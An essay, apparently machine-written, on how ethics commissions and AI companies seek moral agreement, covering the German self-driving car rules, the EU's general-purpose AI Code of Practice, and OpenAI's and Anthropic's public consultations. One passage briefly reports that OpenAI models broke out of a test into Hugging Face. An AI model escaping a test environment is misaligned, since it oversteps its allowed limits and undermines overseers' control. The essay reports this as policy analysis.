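The members could not agree on what the car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable to them, but they admitted that they had not reached a consensus "in every respect" and asked for more research. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, complains that they never found a consistent explanation for their rule. The complaint is fair, although the members were open about their disagreement.

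As Kirchmair puts it, a law meant to guide software has to contain numbers. Cass Sunstein praised judges for leaving large questions open, which they can do because another judge will decide the next case. An engineer programming a car has to answer such questions before it leaves the factory.

### What the law kept

The government welcomed the report and promised binding rules. Its action plan, Bundesregierung (2017), listed what the law should require for unavoidable accidents: cars should avoid such situations where possible, put people before property, and never rank people by personal features. The list did not mention offsetting victims against one another.

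Parliament followed the same pattern in 2021, when it passed the first comprehensive national law on self-driving vehicles. The Act requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal features. It neither forbids systems that count victims nor requires them to save the greater number. The notes to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) credit the commission and explain that a list of rules for particular dilemmas would always be incomplete.

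A 2022 decree added that a car may not put its passengers' lives ahead of other people's. Kirchmair reports that lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", because a Mercedes representative had said that the company's cars would protect their occupants first. Daimler, which made Mercedes cars, had a board member on the commission, but only a legal requirement settled the point for every manufacturer.

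The ban on weighing lives by personal features still appears in Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the Road Traffic Act as amended in May 2026. But it is not always clear what counts as a personal feature. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, ask whether a car may hit a jaywalker to spare someone who is obeying the rules. The ban forbids this if breaking the law counts as a personal feature. Lütge, the former commission member, and his colleagues think the state, not companies, should answer such questions.

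Kirchmair also cites the Moral Machine, an online study of more than two million people, most of whom thought a car should save five people even if one died as a result. He thinks this casts some doubt on the German position, but warns against basing the law on surveys alone. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Norbert Paulo and Kirchmair insist that the public has to decide whom cars should save.

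Self-driving cars rarely face a choice between certain deaths, but they constantly compare the chances of a collision, for example when they choose how much room to leave between a cyclist and a lorry. Moving away from the cyclist makes her safer but puts the passengers closer to the lorry. Committee members who would never agree on whom to kill might agree on a distance, because they can compromise over a few centimetres and still keep their principles.

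### Three bodies with less agreement

The German commission had two advantages that a pair of bodies set up by technology companies lacked. A minister had asked for its advice, which the government could turn into law, and the constitution's guarantee of human dignity gave its members a shared starting point.

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council to advise it on matters such as facial recognition. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James because of her record on transgender rights and immigration. One member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

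Google could reasonably argue that a council on contested questions needs conservatives. Its employees could reply that some views deny other people equal standing and that a committee should exclude those views. This is Martin Benjamin's problem of deciding which positions count as reasonable, and Google tried to solve it alone by choosing the members. If the council had begun with an agreed way of choosing members, it might have survived the argument.

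Google had wanted the council to help apply the AI principles it published in 2018, which included a promise not to build weapons. In February 2025 the company unilaterally dropped that promise.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI lasted longer. Like the German commission, it advised a body that could propose laws, and it started from fundamental rights, including human dignity. But it had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, and it covered AI in general. In April 2019 it published guidelines for trustworthy AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had worked with a colleague on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry representatives and other members had the phrase removed, and that the final text included only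 "critical concerns". He accused companies of using ethics debates to delay regulation. He was not proud of the compromise, but he also called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

Metzinger later got part of what he wanted. The expert group recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals in June 2019, and the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. The Act does not cover military uses, including autonomous weapons. The expert group's contribution is hard to judge because many other people were lobbying for the same ban. Still, a member who loses an argument over a committee's wording may later see a legislature adopt their position.

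Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and then brought in universities and campaign groups. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, saying it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and the partnership was unlikely to support one.

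The Partnership on AI has published guidance on synthetic media and on releasing large models. But its members cannot bind one another, and when they fail to agree, companies can keep selling their products. A campaign group that wants a ban therefore has little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

### A code with nearly a thousand participants

The most ambitious recent attempt is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to document them and respect copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act left the details to the code, and the EU's AI Office began organising the drafting in September 2024.

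Nearly 1,000 people took part, including company staff, academics, copyright holders and campaigners. They worked in four groups but did not write the text or vote on it. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote a draft, collected comments and revised it. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July.

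The leading model companies also had separate workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl objected that this gave the companies privileged access. The chairs needed to know which tests were feasible, and only the companies could tell them in any detail. But companies giving that advice can easily start arguing for rules that suit them.

One change between drafts shows what was at stake. Early drafts put large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to an optional list, and civil society groups protested. The final text names four risks that companies must always assess:

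- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more say over which of these they take further.

The result resembles a compromise in that each side got something, but only the companies could accept or refuse it, because only they could sign. A campaigner who thought discrimination mattered as much as cyberattacks could comment on each draft but had no further say. John Marshall was in a similar position on the Warnock Committee, but he had a vote and could print his dissent in the report.

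OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and has to show in some other way that it does. Companies therefore had a practical reason to sign whatever they thought of the contents, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would keep to the Code without the Act behind it.

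The Code mainly covers what a company must do before it releases a model, with much less on how the model should behave. The company has to describe the model's risks, decide how much risk is acceptable and justify that decision. People with different moral views can agree on such a procedure. But it leaves the company to decide the moral question of how much danger to impose on the public, and the AI Office checks its answer.

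Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to fix problems, fine them and have a model withdrawn (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matches the Code just before the deadline.

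The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes continuing criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

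The Code's wording also needs work. One commitment covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. In October 2026, more than a year after the final text, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out to explain what this commitment means and what companies should do first. Companies facing fines need a clearer statement of who must do what than a voluntary code has to give.

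### The UN Dialogue and the campaign for a citizens' track

The EU's rules protect people in Europe, but the same models are used almost everywhere. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which does not make binding rules but lets governments, companies, researchers and civil society compare approaches. It first met in Geneva in July 2026, and a second meeting is due in New York in 2027.

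The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants ordinary people to take part through local assemblies and global citizen deliberation. About thirty organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Ugandan Women in AI. The campaign launched a white paper in July and sent its recommendations for the next Dialogue at the end of the month. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

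Public demand for AI regulation has surged, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of what sort of regulation people want. An assembly that has heard evidence on a specific rule could give a much more detailed view.

It is less clear who would act on the answer. France's convention on the end of life had a parliament that could act on its conclusions, but the UN Dialogue does not. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, draws on research showing that participation becomes token when organisers consult people only after making the main decisions. A citizens' track would be more useful if its members helped choose the questions and governments had to reply in public.

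### What differs from bioethics

Members of bioethics committees have interests too, as the embryologist Anne McLaren did on the Warnock Committee, but the facts she explained were in textbooks. AI companies know things about their models that outsiders cannot check, and a rule may cost them a lot of money. To deal with this, the Code's drafters took evidence from companies but left the writing to independent chairs. This is probably the right way to divide the work, but it works only if the chairs can find out when a company is exaggerating.

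A company can also change its own rules. British scientists could not extend the fourteen-day limit on embryo research without Parliament, but Google needed nobody's permission to drop its promise on weapons. Developers can likewise change the documents that set out how their models should behave without outside permission, whoever they consulted beforehand.

More than a billion people use AI systems each month, and they do not share a constitution. Even the Moral Machine's results varied by region. People in East Asia were less inclined to spare the young at the expense of the old. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose writers include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for "many legitimate centers of oversight" and room for communities to adapt AI to their own values. This resembles New Jersey's religious exemption from the brain-death standard.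 It should work for questions such as how a chatbot talks about marriage or prayer, but it will not work for cyberattacks, because a model that one community leaves unguarded can harm people elsewhere.

Software also forces vague agreements into a precise form. Mushkani describes a two-year project in which 30 community organisations helped train an image generator to produce more inclusive public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images, and majority votes turned their judgments into training data. The trained model's images were more popular than the original's, but many comparisons still ended with no preference. Someone may have no preference because two streets are equally good, or because one is safer and the other more welcoming. A majority vote does not distinguish these cases,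 so a disagreement that a committee would have recorded can disappear in training.

Finally, AI changes quickly. The fourteen-day limit stood for decades before scientists could reach it, so its supporters had time to win people over. The German commission avoided the problem by writing about fully self-driving cars before anyone could buy one. But companies released new kinds of models while the Code's drafters were still working. Rules about procedure stay useful longer than rules about particular abilities. This is a good reason for the Code's approach, although procedural rules also leave more of the moral decision to the company.

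### Why such bodies may still be worth having

Without a mixed body, a company would often decide alone. Even a weak committee can make the company give reasons that outsiders can examine. The Code requires its safety signatories to write down how they assess risk and who is responsible, so the AI Office can check them against what they wrote.

A committee can also find the part of a dispute that people already agree on and have it made law before companies build their products, as with the German ban on ranking victims by age or gender. The commission was useful even where it failed, because the question it left open about numbers showed later writers exactly what the law had left out.

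These successes required someone other than the regulated company to adopt and enforce the rule. The German government did this for cars, but Google's council and the Partnership on AI had nobody to do so.

The German case may make the task look easier than it is, though. Accidents that force a choice between victims are rare, and a ban on choosing by age costs a carmaker almost nothing. A rule that keeps a profitable model off the market would strain an agreement much more. The Code's signatories may be the first to face that test, because the AI Office now has the power to order a model's withdrawal.

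## Do AI companies' surveys and consultations amount to deliberation?

The EU's code largely lets companies decide how their chatbots behave, including how a chatbot should reply to a Christian girl who writes that she is considering an abortion. Developers write these decisions down in a document that OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026) defines such a document as "a description of the intended values and behavior for an AI system". Carlsmith helped write the constitution for Anthropic's model, Claude. A company can give the document to a model as instructions, but Carlsmith thinks it matters more in training, where developers use it to create and grade the examples the model learns from.

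Employees write these documents and decide what goes into them. Carlsmith says that very few people wrote Claude's, with input from many colleagues. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee may propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the result. Staff often reach real consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. The National Commission's members also found it easier to agree on particular cases, but they did not all work for the same employer.

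Both companies have also asked outsiders for their views. Whether this counts as deliberation depends on what the outsiders can do. Members of the Warnock Committee argued face to face, changed the question about embryos and printed their dissents. They could not bind Parliament, but Parliament had to debate and vote in public. We can likewise ask whether the participants in a company's consultation meet, whether they can change the question or dissent publicly, and whether anything holds the company to the result.

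### Ranking four answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They all had to read English, though they could write in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. The study went as follows:

1. Researchers chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer.
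2. Each participant took between 5 and 20 of these prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.
3. A language model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.
4. The researchers looked for the biggest gaps between the two sets of rankings and drafted changes to the Model Spec.
5. OpenAI reviewed the drafts internally and decided which to adopt.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. If this means that they put a given pair of answers in the same order, the result is clearly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. But the model had already been trained on human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

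OpenAI drafted changes in two ways. In one, a language model proposed new wording and kept whatever brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

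OpenAI adopted some changes, including a clarification about political discussion, but not two popular ones. Participants wanted the model to write more political content tailored to particular readers, but OpenAI feared this could enable large-scale manipulation. They also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research.

The refusal on political content is reasonable, because each participant judged one conversation at a time and nobody asked them to consider a campaign that sends a different message to each of a million voters. That omission is also a good argument for deliberation, since members of a citizens' assembly could have heard about the danger from an expert and then decided whether they still wanted the change.

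OpenAI admits that it never showed the final proposals to the participants, so it may have misread what they wanted. It also focused on preferences that most of them shared and left their disagreements for later research. Suppose 600 people prefer one answer and 400 another. A new rule that follows the 600 will raise average agreement, but it settles the question by a fairly crude head count and gives the 400 no reason to accept the rule.

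OpenAI had earlier run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and some proposed rules. In March 2026 it still listed collective alignment among the projects it was investing in, but did not describe a second round.

### Asking which value is wiser

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans went online to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The researchers then trained a model on the rules that had broad support among people with different opinions.

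Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that principles collected in this way are usually vague. One was that "the AI should always do the right thing". Nearly anyone can vote for that, because everyone can decide for themselves what the right thing is. Another was that the AI should not give advice, which is clearer but would leave the girl without any.

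They proposed a "moral graph" instead, which is a map of the values people think a chatbot should act on and of which values they consider wiser. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, tested the idea on 500 people chosen to represent the American population. OpenAI, where Lowe was a researcher during most of the work, paid for the trial. Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes the procedure, which took each person about 15 to 20 minutes:

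1. A chatbot asks the participant how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult message, such as the girl's.
2. If the participant offers a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asks about personal experiences and role models to find the value behind it. Someone who first says that the girl should talk to her religious leader may mainly want her to have wise mentors.
3. The chatbot writes this value on a card, and the participant edits the card until it is right.
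4. The participant reads three short stories, written by a language model, about people who used to act on one value and now act on another. The participant says whether each person has become wiser.
5. If most people say yes and few think the opposite, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrow applies only in a particular context, such as when the user is in distress.

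Republicans and Democrats came up with slightly different values, but they often agreed that a third value was wiser than either. On abortion, they agreed that it was better to help a confused person work through her confusion than to help her follow her intuition. The values that participants judged wisest often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion themselves. Singer and Wells wanted governments to appoint moral experts in advance, whereas here the other participants picked out the experience they found valuable without knowing whose it was.

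Participants rarely disagreed about which way an arrow should point. Of 71 possible arrows with enough data, the researchers dropped only two over such disagreement. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out on top.

The researchers made progress by changing the question, much as Warnock did. People who disagree about whether abortion is wrong may still agree about how to talk to a frightened girl. But changing the question also made agreement easier by leaving out part of the dispute. The institute gives "Every Life is Precious" as an example of a partisan line that the chatbot should look behind for an underlying value. For many opponents of abortion, there is no other value behind it, because they believe the fetus should be protected because its life counts. The Lane Committee became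 unanimous partly because its instructions excluded the same belief from discussion.

The agreement may also be less specific than it looks. Everyone can accept that the girl should have wise mentors, but one participant may be thinking of her priest and another of a doctor at an abortion clinic. If she asks for the address of the nearest clinic, the developer still has to decide whether the chatbot should give it.

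Each arrow rests on few judgments, too. If all 500 people judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgments, or at most about 21 on average for each of the 71 arrows. A story about someone who has moved on from an old value probably encourages readers to see the change as growth. Nobody had yet used a model trained on the graph, and the institute expects people to be less satisfied once these graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

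*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) builds on the moral graph and contrasts it with voting, because an algorithm can search the graph for a group's wisest values instead of treating values as competing preferences. The two methods do differ, since people building the graph have to think about what someone could learn by changing their mind. But the researchers still draw each arrow in the graph by counting how many people agree, so a minority can lose as it can in a vote.

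People who contribute to a moral graph never have to answer each other's objections. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried having AI agents argue on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person and then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents, while a separate model drafts the policy.

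In early trials, the agents represented simulated people and wrote general statements on how to govern large groups of AI agents. They agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers then asked the agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, which produced real disagreement. Agents instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative won more for the people they represented, so a person who knew this could gain influence without having a better argument.

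In a later experiment with 746 real people, most preferred to take part in the discussion themselves. They were less keen on having an agent speak for them, and liked giving their views to a single AI system least. Agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part directly, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. But even those who took part directly talked to four AI agents, so no participant had to face another person who disagreed.

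Anthis and colleagues suggest that such agents could discuss a company's confidential information. That would help with a problem the drafters of the EU's code had, which is that outsiders rarely know what a company knows about its models. But people would have to trust an agent to represent them using facts they could not see.

### Conversations at Anthropic

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Fauria (2026) quotes this in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* and reports scholars' warnings that religious traditions often contradict one another. Contradictory duties, such as a duty to refuse blood transfusions and a duty to accept them, cannot be averaged.

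Anthropic has spent much of 2026 talking to religious thinkers. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May, says the company had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company wanted to learn how good character forms in people, and whether this could help in training an AI model. It said it was not trying to give Claude the worldview of any one tradition.

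Anthropic chose whom to invite to its meetings. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Greg Cootsona, who directs the organisation AI and Faith, was invited by email. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, was invited through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names. About fifteen Christian thinkers came in late March, and a meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants. Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists interested in philosophy, counts more than a dozen such meetings.

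These meetings were closer to a committee's work than any survey is, because people could answer one another and raise new questions. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, told Fauria that her group discussed topics ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Staff explained the models in plain language before the guests responded. Sullivan found the discussion more rigorous than her discussions with other technology companies, and compared Anthropic's culture to that of a good college campus.

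Less is known about what the participants disagreed on. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times report by Elizabeth Dias, says many had to sign agreements not to reveal Anthropic's unpublished research. Anthropic also asked them to keep key parts of many conversations confidential. A company can have good reasons to protect its research, and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers did talk to Dias. But unlike readers of the Warnock report, readers of Claude's constitution cannot find out which objections were heard and rejected.

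Dias found that the talks were also meant to raise the possibility that Claude is conscious. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer, realised over dinner that his hosts were treating Claude as a conscious being. Many guests arrived sceptical. Some remained uneasy, but many left willing to take the idea seriously, and a few were persuaded. They may have been right to change their minds, but Anthropic picked the guests, supplied the facts and had a view of its own, so it could easily have influenced them more than they influenced it.

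### A mentor turned into a tool

The clearest result of the dialogues so far is an experiment. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to the role of other people in moral development. A mentor can act as an outside conscience when someone feels pressure to betray their own values. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments.

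Claude often used the reminder tool just before taking a consequential step, and noted its own conflict of interest. On several internal tests, versions of Claude with the tool misbehaved markedly less. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. It could find out by giving another group of models a tool that returns a neutral sentence instead of the reminder.

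This finding is useful, but it concerns how to make a model keep to its values, not which values it should have. John Evans complained that bioethics commissions had moved from debating ends to debating means, and the same thing may be happening here. In *Manufacturing Virtue*, Chapman (2026) makes a related objection as a Christian, arguing that asking Christians to make a machine moral so that it will do what people want turns their faith into "an instrument for creating goodness on demand". On this view, Christian virtue depends on a love that nobody can produce by training or detect from behaviour alone.

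Many religious people would presumably be glad if their tradition helped prevent harm, whatever the company's motives. But Chapman's argument shows why someone might refuse to take part, and Anthropic doesn't hear from people who refuse.

The anthropologist Webb Keane objects to the idea that a company can extract moral principles from a religion. He told Fauria that people tend to think of religion as a "rule book", a description that fits the Abrahamic faiths, with their scriptures, better than others. Keane fears that training an AI on such principles would favour some traditions and distort those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that AI will mix traditions until it "makes sense of none of it".

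Anthropic can answer that it asked how character forms rather than for a list of rules. Given how the reminder tool worked, this seems only a partial answer. The scholars had described a relationship, but Claude received a short text that could only remind it of commitments it already had. A human mentor knows the person, may disagree with them and can tell them that their values are mistaken.

### Is it ethics-washing?

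Some critics suspect companies of ethics-washing, or consulting moral authorities mainly to improve their reputation. Green denies this, and told Scientific American that Anthropic seemed sincere and that religious thinkers would quickly have noticed if it were not. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks it may be more useful to look at executives' actions and business incentives than at their intentions.

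Véliz's test is better for outsiders because they cannot see anyone's intentions. By this test, the evidence is thin. Even Green recalled that people at his meeting wondered "what do we do with this information now that we have it". Anthropic says that it sought comments from people in different fields and traditions while it was writing Claude's constitution. In May, it said only that it hoped the later dialogues might inform the constitution, and it did not point to a passage that they had changed. The dialogues may have influenced the writers in ways that are hard to trace, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

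### Who can hold the company to its word?

The three methods differ a good deal in what participants can do, but none of them gives the participants any power over the company.

| | OpenAI's survey | Moral graph | Anthropic's dialogues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do participants meet? | No | No | Yes |
| Can they change the question? | No, staff chose the prompts | Partly, by supplying the values | Partly, since the talks ranged widely |
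| Is their disagreement public? | Partly, through published data and a list of refused changes | Partly, through published data | Very little, except in interviews |
| Can they bind the company? | No | No | No |

OpenAI deserves credit for saying which popular changes it refused. Anthropic's participants had a much better conversation, but the public knows less about the results. A company could easily hold real discussions and then publish the main recommendations, with its reasons for rejecting any of them.

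Ethics commissions usually cannot bind anyone either. But an elected parliament decided whether to follow the Warnock Committee's advice, whereas an AI company decides for itself whether to take the advice it requests, and it earns money from the product. Lawfare points out that no democratic process produces AI constitutions, and that no independent body settles disputes about what they mean. The law professor Aziz Huq therefore objects to the word "constitution". In University of Chicago Law School's *Aziz Huq explores issues of AI alignment*, he says that companies borrow terms that suggest public accountability and benefit from the confusion, even if they are sincere.

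*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that a very thorough AI constitution does harm, because the more questions it appears to resolve, the less room seems to remain for the public to decide them. One example is whether armies should use AI to choose bombing targets, which the article rightly says is a matter for legislatures and treaties. But a vague document would leave the same decisions with the company and make them harder to criticise. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against treating the document as final than against writing it in detail.

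Carlsmith, speaking only for himself, largely agrees that companies should not have the final say. He thinks they should have to publish their constitutions and any changes, so that people can protest if a company removes an important limit. He looks mainly to elected governments for democratic control, and trusts them more than a focus group or a panel of experts. He adds that American democracy would not be enough, since AI models affect people all over the world.

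The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggests a smaller step in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic would promise to consult the philosopher Amanda Askell and the latest version of Claude about every change to the constitution, and to say publicly if it overruled either. Askell works for Anthropic and Claude is its model, so this would not bring in anyone from outside. But the company could make the same promise to a group of outsiders. They still could not block a change, but the public would know if Anthropic overruled them.

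### Can everyone have their own chatbot?

Companies might need less agreement if each user could decide how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. The model should refuse to help anyone build a bomb, but it should normally make fun of a user who asks it to. OpenAI has also raised the possibility of several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different outlook.

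Personal settings work well when a behaviour mainly affects the person who chose it. A Muslim who wants a chatbot to discuss prayer respectfully and an atheist who wants it to be blunt about religion do not have to agree.

Somebody still has to decide which options to offer and which to make the default. OpenAI calls defaults powerful, presumably because many people never change them. Cosmos Institute says options are worth little to people who have lost the ability to choose among them. If Claude frames a moral problem before the user has thought about it, that framing may already settle part of the answer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the institute that the company had not measured whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it.

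Personal settings cannot resolve disputes about harm to other people. For example, a political campaign could choose a model that manipulates voters. Partly for this reason, the Meaning Alignment Institute wants a single model that people on all sides consider wise. It fears that if models were tuned separately, competition between their owners in marketing and politics would make the models worse.

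The girl who asks about abortion is a harder case. A Catholic family could choose a chatbot that suggests talking to a priest, and another family could choose one that also gives the address of a clinic. Neither would have to read advice it found offensive. But if the Catholic parents believe that abortion kills a child, they also object to what the chatbot tells the other family's daughter. Opting out fails here for the same reason it fails in embryo research. And if the girl is fifteen, she and her parents may want different settings, so the company has to decide whose choice counts.

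Anthropic cannot let users decide the question Navon faced over dinner either. If Claude has moral status, a user who switches off its objections to abuse may be wronging it. If it has none, protecting it could burden people for no reason. Anthropic has to adopt some policy for all its users, whether or not the philosophers and rabbis agree.

Public agreement is therefore most valuable for the rules that users cannot change themselves, but the public is also least likely to influence those rules. OpenAI said in its survey report that the higher a rule stood in the Model Spec's hierarchy, the less willing the company would be to adopt a public proposal about that rule.
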